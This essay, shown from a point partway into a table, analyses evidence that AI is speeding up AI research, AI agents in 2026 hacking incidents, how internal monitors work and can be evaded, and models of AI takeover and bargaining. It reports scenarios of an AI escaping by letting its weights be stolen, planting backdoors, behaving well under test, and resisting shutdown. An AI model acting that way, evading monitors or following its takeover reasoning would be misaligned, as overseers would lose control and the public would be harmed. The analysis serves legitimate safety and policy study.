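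| Source of the estimate | Increase | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times | Pace of progress, reported by Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Pace of progress, reported by Anthropic |
| METR's benchmark trend | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| METR's trend with other companies' models added | 1.4 times | Released and unreleased models |
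| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | Pace of progress at Anthropic |
| Anthropic staff | About 12 times | Their own productivity, in informal polls |
| 349 technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Median change in the value of their own work, in a survey |

(A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that its developer publishes with it.)

METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Respondents to the wider survey, by METR (2026), reported a median threefold gain in speed, well above the gain in value, and METR gives reasons to doubt even the smaller figure.

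Code output is also a poor guide to the pace of research. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a note listed in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher achieves, which is a large effect but much smaller than eightfold.

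### Why the pace increased

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It roughly estimates that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. That would mean AI's help alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI helped mainly by assisting researchers, since it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

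According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the finding went against what METR's team had expected. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic in May, saying that the company's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak, and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

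But few people can check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that more detail would have given others a roadmap for going faster. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own staff disagreed about parts of the evidence.

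The measurements could also be misleading. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Adding other companies' models lowers the trend to 1.4 times. METR thinks this figure could be more accurate if Anthropic was just catching up after trailing the frontier in 2025. It could also be too low if other companies tuned their earlier models to do well on these tests.

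Public data are some evidence of an acceleration. The top score on Epoch's index rose from 161, for a model released in April 2026, to 174 in November, or about 23 points a year (own arithmetic). But Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds new tests, and a single strong model can change a rate measured over such a short period.

### A jump or a loop

Even if progress has doubled in speed, it may not keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper introduced in METR's *Notes*, models whether feedback from AI to AI research could sustain an acceleration by itself. A simplified calculation shows what the answer depends on.

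Suppose each generation of AI takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If each generation also makes research 1.3 times as fast, the next takes 1.5 / 1.3, or about 1.15, times as long to build, so progress slows down even as AI helps more. If each generation makes research 1.7 times as fast, the next takes only 0.88 times as long, and the intervals keep shrinking (own arithmetic). Progress speeds up only if each generation increases the speed of research by a larger factor than the amount of research needed grows. METR's twofold estimate gives the speed at one moment, so neither factor can be worked out from it.

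METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would clearly stop progress over the following 12 months, so it considered the risk of further acceleration significant. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it said it might be missing some.

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, put METR's estimate into its own model. The model gives about two years of progress at the old rate during 2027 if the speed-up was a one-time jump and the new pace continues, and four to five years if each gain speeds up the next. That is about 30 points on Anthropic's index in the first case and 60 to 75 in the second (own arithmetic), so results during 2027 should help to tell them apart. Writers at the publication Scheme pointed out that METR's data fit both cases.

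All six AI Futures forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They describe their analysis as highly preliminary. The forecasts are also uncertain because they start from METR's figure, which is one organisation's judgement of one company.

Even a strong loop inside Anthropic wouldn't necessarily widen its lead over other companies. OpenAI also uses AI in its research and aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. If both companies speed up equally, the gap in months between them stays the same.

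The lag figures are a first, weak test of Davidson and Kokotajlo's disagreement about copying. If copying sped up as much as invention, the lag in months should have fallen as the frontier accelerated. Epoch's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four instead. This slightly favours Kokotajlo, who expects copying to fall behind. But the acceleration had been under way for only a few months, and METR measured it partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic could copy.

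Theft could shorten the lag suddenly. According to AI Futures, China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and could then follow within a few months.

### AI agents that reached real systems

An AI system acting without permission could gain strength more directly by using its access to one computer system to enter another. The Indian Express reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026.

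One of these incidents involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August METR published an investigation into how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

An attack can grow when more agents join it, as Cortés's army grew when other cities joined him. If all the recruits are agents that a developer is already running, growth stops once all of them have joined, unless they can start more copies of themselves. For an attack to compound from one system to the next, access to each system would also have to make the next one easier to enter, and collaboration between agents doesn't show that it does.

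Nobody has shown that the agents in the 2026 incidents were seeking lasting control. An agent with a limited goal has little reason to take over more systems once it has reached that goal, but an agent whose goal required more power might keep taking them over.

In response to the incidents, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If every leading company slowed down equally, defenders would gain time and the leads between companies would stay about the same. A company that slowed down alone would give its rivals a chance to catch up.

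A developer can shut down agents that run on its own computers, but not an agent that has copied itself elsewhere or an open-weight model that someone else is running. Open-weight models are already quite capable of attacking software. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that one of them, GLM-5.3, had produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Epoch had set the model this task, so the result is evidence of ability, not of unauthorised action.

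### What monitoring can miss

Developers' tests for unauthorised behaviour may be a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary use, because models can increasingly recognise these tests and might behave better in them. In a November 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI investigators examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

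In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform and made more than a billion decisions, according to Globaia. A live monitor checks each action before it runs and blocks about one in 47,000. If each decision counts as one action, that is more than 21,000 blocked actions a month (own arithmetic), though many may have been harmless.

People review every blocked action within a week. A second monitor reads everything afterwards and flags about 100,000 records a week. Automatic filters reduce these to about 50 for people to read. The live monitor is meant to stop fast, irreversible harm, such as an agent copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Catching slower harms depends on the second monitor and on the filters passing the right cases to people.

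Research gives mixed evidence on how easily agents can evade such checks. In August 2025, METR's Vincent Cheng and Thomas Kwa found that models from three companies struggled to evade monitors. Two months later, they and Neev Parikh found that small models could learn to evade larger monitors, although the monitors detected harder hidden tasks more easily. Both studies predate the agents in the 2026 incidents.

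Monitoring also can't detect incidents where it isn't running, and Anthropic's August risk report includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi. The known incidents are therefore a minimum count. The missing cases are not a random sample, because attacks that a company's staff notice are more likely to be recorded than cases where an agent takes a little access and leaves no obvious trace.

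## Whether an AI power grab would be all-or-nothing once begun

An AI agent that quietly gains access to a few servers is a long way from controlling a country. The view that such a start would end in either complete control or complete defeat depends on four claims, and few writers accept all of them: the attacker can turn each gain into further gains, it does so faster than anyone can respond, no partial outcome is stable, and nobody can call the attempt off.

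### Who holds each step

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters think that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and its rivals can only grow. Even a small lead would then become insurmountable, and the leader could turn it into military superiority. Supporters of the opposing "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many human tasks without allowing one actor to prevail over all others.

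The second step needs very fast progress. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom suggested that AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days rather than years. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, such expectations fit an older idea of AI as explicitly programmed software that needs no lengthy training. Systems like today's would take months or years, so several projects would be more likely to advance together.

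Bostrom also gives a version of the third step. In the open phase of his takeover scenario, which *Superintelligence 8* summarises, the AI might kill humans at the outset because any it left in place could resist or build a competing AI. This is a claim about motives, and a system with a modest goal might have no such motive. In EleutherAI's model, for example, uncooperative systems settle at about a quarter of AI labour without any side winning.

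The fourth step is that an AI caught seeking power has little to gain by stopping, since it can expect its developers to shut it down or retrain it, and that humans may get no second chance. Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), places the "first critical try" at the first point when AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. From then on, people depend on the systems not wanting to. He doesn't count earlier attempts as critical, because people can survive them and learn from them. He thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from reaching that point, and that it isn't obvious one ever will.

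*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, accepts the first step but ends differently. Agent-4, an AI whose goals conflict with its developer's, expects to be shut down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with China's leading AI. It later publishes its weights and persuades more than a dozen governments to use it. The two AIs gain control of many weapons but put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they settle for a deal that divides the universe. The AI Futures Project chose this ending partly because it was easier to model than the alternative, in which the deal collapses and a world war follows.

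### What an attacker could gain

Computing power is the most general kind of gain. With more chips, an AI can run more copies of itself, do more research and earn more money, all of which can help it get more chips. But advanced chips are mostly in large data centres, and an owner who knows which machines are affected can switch them off within minutes. Making new chips is also slow. In the AI Futures scenario, three very advanced AIs expect to need nearly a year to make enough chips to run a new system on most of the world's AI hardware. So an attacker would do better to take over existing machines or persuade their owners to lend them.

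An AI could earn or steal money and use it to buy computing power and pay people. Banks can freeze an account within hours or days of noticing a problem, although cryptocurrency is harder to freeze. In the online discussion *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), Paul Christiano argued that governments would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to steal everyone else's. Another participant replied that an AI could steal identities and take over a company's accounts and signatures instead of robbing it. That might delay detection, but the theft would become harder to hide as the sums grew.

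Once the first system exists, copying it costs almost nothing, as Bostrom points out, but each copy needs hardware to run on. Agent-4 keeps a simple escape as a last resort because afterwards it would have little computing power and no powerful allies. Copying mainly makes a system harder to destroy. When Agent-4 publishes its weights, the authorities remove them from the major platforms, but too late to stop governments from obtaining them. Once the weights have spread like this, defenders can't delete every copy, so they have to search data centres for those running at large scale.

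Most predictions of very rapid growth rely on AI research as a feedback loop, in which better AIs design better successors. This research needs a lot of computing power for experiments, which puts an AI that has escaped its developer at a disadvantage. In the scenario, the United States runs more than 300,000 automated researchers and overtakes Agent-4 within weeks. An AI that still works for its developer is in a much stronger position. Agent-4's original plan is to use its developer's machines to make its successors loyal to itself. The developer could stop this immediately if it noticed, but the work would look like ordinary research.

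An attacker can use factories, robots and weapons to take territory, which supplies materials and electricity for more factories. This loop is slow at first, and defenders can find and bomb a factory. Tom Davidson estimated that productive capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. A cyberattack on existing weapons avoids the delay. Agent-4 hides backdoors in military software, which are harder to find than a factory, though neither it nor its ally gets into any country's nuclear command system. A biological weapon needs little industry, but it only weakens the defenders and doesn't give the attacker more chips.

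Human supporters can provide all of these things at once. If a government runs an AI on its national data centres, the AI gains hardware, protection and perhaps weapons. More people may then join because it looks likely to win. In the 2014 discussion, Kokotajlo suggested that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them. Supporters can also leave. In the scenario, the United States threatens Agent-4's hosts with trade restrictions and offers 15% of its AI computing power to countries that accept inspections, and many accept within weeks.

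An AI can gain copies and supporters very quickly, but the copies need hardware and the supporters can change their minds. Hardware and factories give it more durable power, though they grow more slowly and are easier to find.

### Ten doublings

An actor with 0.1% of some important resource, such as computing power, would need about ten doublings relative to everyone else to match the rest of the world combined, because 2^10 is about 1,000. Defenders might therefore have about 40 months before parity if each doubling takes four months, or about 20 weeks if each takes two weeks.

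These doublings measure the actor's resources relative to everyone else's. If everyone else's resources double once a year, the actor has to double its own every three months to gain on them at the slower rate. Nobody has observed an AI growing at either rate, and a constant rate is an assumption. The table shows some consequences, based on my own calculations.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 weeks |
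| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to reach about 3% of the total | 20 months | 10 weeks |
| Time to reach parity | 40 months | 20 weeks |
| Relative growth during a two-month response | 1.4 times | 20 times |
| Setback if defenders remove 90% of its resources | 13 months | 7 weeks |
| Chance of reaching parity with a 5% risk of complete shutdown each week | 1 in 7,500 | 36% |

A company can switch off its own agents quickly, but recognising a problem takes time. People at Anthropic review blocked actions within a week. Other responses are slower. American aircraft struck Islamic State about two months after Mosul fell, and passing a new law or building a chip factory usually takes years.

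At the slower pace, a response that took two months could begin when the actor already had 40% of the total and still take effect before parity. At the faster pace, it would have to begin by about week 11, when the actor had less than 5% and might not look very dangerous, and it would have to work on the first attempt.

A single shutdown reverses the outcome if it reaches every copy and every resource the actor has. If it removes 90% of them, the actor loses a little over three doublings of growth and can start again from what remains. The setback lasts longer if defenders also close the route the actor used to grow.

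An actor may not need to reach parity, however. A participant in KatjaGrace's discussion argued that control of a small but carefully chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. If 1% of the economy sufficed, an actor with 0.1% would need only three or four doublings. Christiano considered a team that would have to grow much more, one with a billion-dollar budget, and thought that even a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

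Christiano also described a route without gradual doublings. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than other resources, a company's share of the world's resources, measured by value, might jump from 0.01% to 90%. He thought this unlikely, and even less likely if people saw the change coming.

### Early failures and repeated attempts

An actor that needs ten doublings to reach parity gives defenders ten chances to interrupt it. If each doubling carries a 10% risk of shutdown, about 35% of attempts reach parity. If the risk is 30%, fewer than 3% do (own arithmetic). The actor's first few successes would then be weak evidence that it will win.

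A capable AI facing these odds could wait. It could behave well, gain influence by permission and act openly only when it expected to win, in which case the early rounds would not look like a conflict. But waiting is risky if competitors are improving. Agent-4 and its ally accept a 10% chance as the basis for bargaining because the United States has more computing power and would soon leave them behind. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* similarly argues that anyone who wants to dominate has a strong incentive to use the first method that seems nearly certain to work, because a rival might catch up.

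Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. If each has a 3% chance of success, at least one of 25 independent attempts succeeds about half the time (own arithmetic). But attempts are independent only if defenders learn nothing between them. *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes Christiano and another researcher, Sam Marks, who both expect trial and error to teach developers a good deal before any critical attempt. Carlsmith agrees that people might catch an AI trying to take over and learn from it. He thinks the main worry is that low-stakes tests will reveal too little about a system's motives, especially if it is working against the tests. Recent models are getting better at recognising tests, which gives that worry some support.

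Physical bottlenecks also make an attack harder. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists several for new weapons, which may need large amounts of power, slow experiments and integration with existing forces, and may fail when first used. An AI that takes over working weapons and data centres avoids many of these delays, but it then depends on systems that people built and may know how to disable.

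AI may become harder to shut down as people rely on it more. Amadori and colleagues describe the concern that it could become so embedded in infrastructure that people would hesitate to switch it off. In the scenario, the treaty that ends the crisis shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months, which leaves the economy in disarray. Governments also have to keep undeclared machines below 5% of the total. If that means the original total, undeclared machines could have up to half as much computing power as the legal ones still running (own arithmetic). A shutdown that misses the attacker's machines can therefore increase the attacker's share of the remaining computing power.

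### Rivals that combine

An actor with 0.1% of the world's resources faces opponents with 999 times as much, provided they act together. Some of those opponents would probably be AI systems, since people might need advanced AI to stop an advanced AI hacker. Whether such a defender is ready in time is the subject of a model by two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. In their model, the first AI eliminates its rivals if

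attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how long the second AI takes to reach the stage the first has already reached. If an attack takes 30 days on average, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the first AI has about a 0.3% chance of eliminating the second, given the spread they assume around those averages. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the attack is almost certain to succeed. They argue that more competing projects would shorten the lag and so make it more likely that several AIs survive.

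In the model, a slow defence can matter as much as a large lead. But the model can't show that the contest must be all-or-nothing, because it defines a successful attack as one that permanently disempowers anyone without a defence. It also assumes that the first AI wants to attack as soon as it can.

Defending AIs could also join the attacker. Carlsmith distinguishes cases where one AI could take over alone from cases where several could do so by coordinating. He thinks the second kind is harder to avoid, because the AIs that keep one another in check may together be stronger than everything else. Blocking private communication between them could help, but he doubts this would work against highly superintelligent systems.

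In a third kind of case, many AIs seek power within a short period without having agreed to do so. A visible first attempt could cause this, because other misaligned AIs might expect a share of the winnings or fear that people will inspect them more closely if the attempt fails. This resembles the defections that helped Cortés, and it could suddenly make the attacker much stronger than its own hardware suggests. If the attempts are months apart, people have time to deal with each before the next begins.

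Other AI systems would join a rebellion only if they had hidden goals that made joining attractive. An early rebellion might equally lead people to find and remove those systems before they act. A defending coalition therefore protects better when its members differ, and when some of its defences don't depend on AI agents.

### Bargains that leave both sides something

Even if one side could win everything by fighting, both might do better with a deal. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies a standard model of war to AIs of roughly human-level power. In that model, each side has some chance of winning whatever is in dispute, but fighting destroys part of it.

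Suppose the AIs have a 30% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources. If they fight, the AIs can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the original total, and humans can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. A deal that gives the AIs between 24% and 44% would leave humans with more than 56%, so both sides would do better with this partial outcome than with war.

The bargaining range disappears if both sides are too confident. If the AIs think they have a 60% chance of winning and humans put their own chance at 80%, the AIs want at least 48% of what is being divided and humans want at least 64%, which adds up to 112% (own arithmetic). Goldstein thinks this disagreement is especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and both sides have reason to bluff.

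Compounding creates a different obstacle. Suppose the same prize will be available this year and next year, and the winner of a war this year gets both. The AIs have a 10% chance of winning now but would have a 90% chance next year. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 prizes. If they wait, they can get at most all of this year's prize and 0.28 of next year's, because by then the AIs could expect 0.72 from fighting. That total of 1.28 is less than 1.44, so humans prefer to fight now even if the AIs offer to give up everything this year.

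If the AIs' chance would rise only to 60%, humans could get up to 1.52 prizes by waiting, and peace would again be possible (own arithmetic). Whether peace is possible depends on how much power shifts before the two sides can bargain again. Goldstein reports that bargaining can often prevent war when power shifts gradually. Rapid growth therefore makes a total outcome more likely, because it gives defenders less time and makes promises about the future less believable.

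Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and humans who allow it to improve itself become weaker too. Allowing only limited self-improvement still shifts some power to the AI. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground, such as the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the territory gains an advantage in the next conflict.

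If war begins anyway, it can stay limited. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that goes all out while its opponent holds back gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. With these numbers, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same (own arithmetic). Human armies have often limited wars using shared boundaries such as coastlines, or rules about civilians. AIs may have no territory or civilians, so similar limits could be hard to find.

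Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, a cap on how fast they grow, and political rights for AI systems. Such rights would give AIs something to lose, but they might also give a hostile AI more power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers ways to make commitments believable, such as tools that let one AI inspect another's reasoning. The AIs in the scenario use a version of this idea when they design a new AI together to enforce their deal and rely on shutdowns and inspections until it is ready.

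Kokotajlo found these events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but said similar things happen quite often in the war games his group runs. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that a world war might have begun. The deal also turns out badly for China's government, which signs the public treaty without knowing about the AIs' private agreement and is later overthrown by an American-led coalition.

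The case for bargaining does not apply when one side is vastly more powerful. Goldstein excludes that situation because the stronger side would have no more need to bargain than people have to bargain with ants. The two sides have to reach a deal while each can still seriously damage the other, and the deal has to protect the weaker side afterwards.

### Striking first

The same reasoning applies to states that expect a rival to gain a decisive advantage. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence will give its holder a military advantage perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that anyone who believes this should also expect rivals to attack a superintelligence project before it is complete. They see only three exceptions: the rivals don't understand the stakes, the project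 remains secret, or the rivals think they can win the race themselves.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of attack could keep the peace by deterring states from seeking AI dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that made the attempt could expect rivals to sabotage it, perhaps first through cyberattacks and eventually by bombing data centres. To keep such threats from leading to war, they recommend clear rules for escalation, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

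This form of deterrence requires that rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and stop it. Large data centres are easy to find, but a software improvement may have no outward sign. If a few weeks of automated research can produce a decisive lead, a state that waits for clear evidence may act too late, but acting on weak evidence may mean attacking a harmless project. Sabotage may also work only temporarily. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a larger weapons programme in secret.

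The threat may not be believable either, because attacking a nuclear power's data centres risks nuclear retaliation. The United States chose not to attack the Soviet Union when it had an early lead in nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival might expect a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike to stay limited. That expectation could make the threat believable enough to encourage restraint, but if it is wrong, a strike could lead to war.

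The belief that early gains compound can do harm even if it is false. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI improves military power gradually, other states can develop their own systems and keep up. Those states would then have little reason to attack, but leaders who expected a sudden leap might attack anyway. An AI that expected people to strike first would have a similar reason to act early.

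Preventive attacks could also help an AI that is trying to take power. In the AI Futures scenario, Iran attacks an American company's data centre with drones to slow American progress. The company's AI is the main defence against Agent-4, which has been encouraging hostility to the United States. The strike damages the defending AI's hardware but not the copies of Agent-4 in other countries.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that nobody races to build superintelligence but will race if it expects the others to. They propose inspections to show that no state is building it. The inspections would have to detect software progress too, which is harder than counting data centres.

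### People who already hold power

The ten-doubling example describes an outsider that starts with almost nothing, but a president, a general or the head of an AI company may already control computing power, money, weapons or access to officials. Someone with a quarter of the relevant resources needs less than two doublings, relative to everyone else's combined resources, to match them. The feedback that normally protects a government from challengers may also help someone who takes power from inside it.

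People who seize power have always needed help from others, and Carlsmith notes that no human today could take over the world without it. Soldiers can refuse orders, and civil servants can delay them or tell the press. If AI systems do these jobs and obey one person, this resistance disappears. Amadori and colleagues call the resulting danger a "snap coup", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system bypasses every political and military authority. An engineer or hacker who holds no office might do this with a hidden backdoor.

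Secrecy matters less to a government than to a rogue employee. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes capabilities that work as open threats, which usually only states can hold, from those that work only if nobody knows about them. A private drone swarm is the second kind, because the authorities would seize it if they found it. Its owner can benefit only by using it, whereas a state may get what it wants by showing its weapons.

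A human ruler is easier to find than a copied AI, and may accept exile, an amnesty or a share of power. Supporters can also abandon a ruler who seems to be losing. But an office-holder can use the law to stop defenders from cutting off computing power or money, and may describe the takeover as a response to an emergency. Intervention against an office-holder is most effective before they can replace the people whose cooperation they still need, while intervention against an AI acting alone is most effective before its copies have hardware and human hosts.
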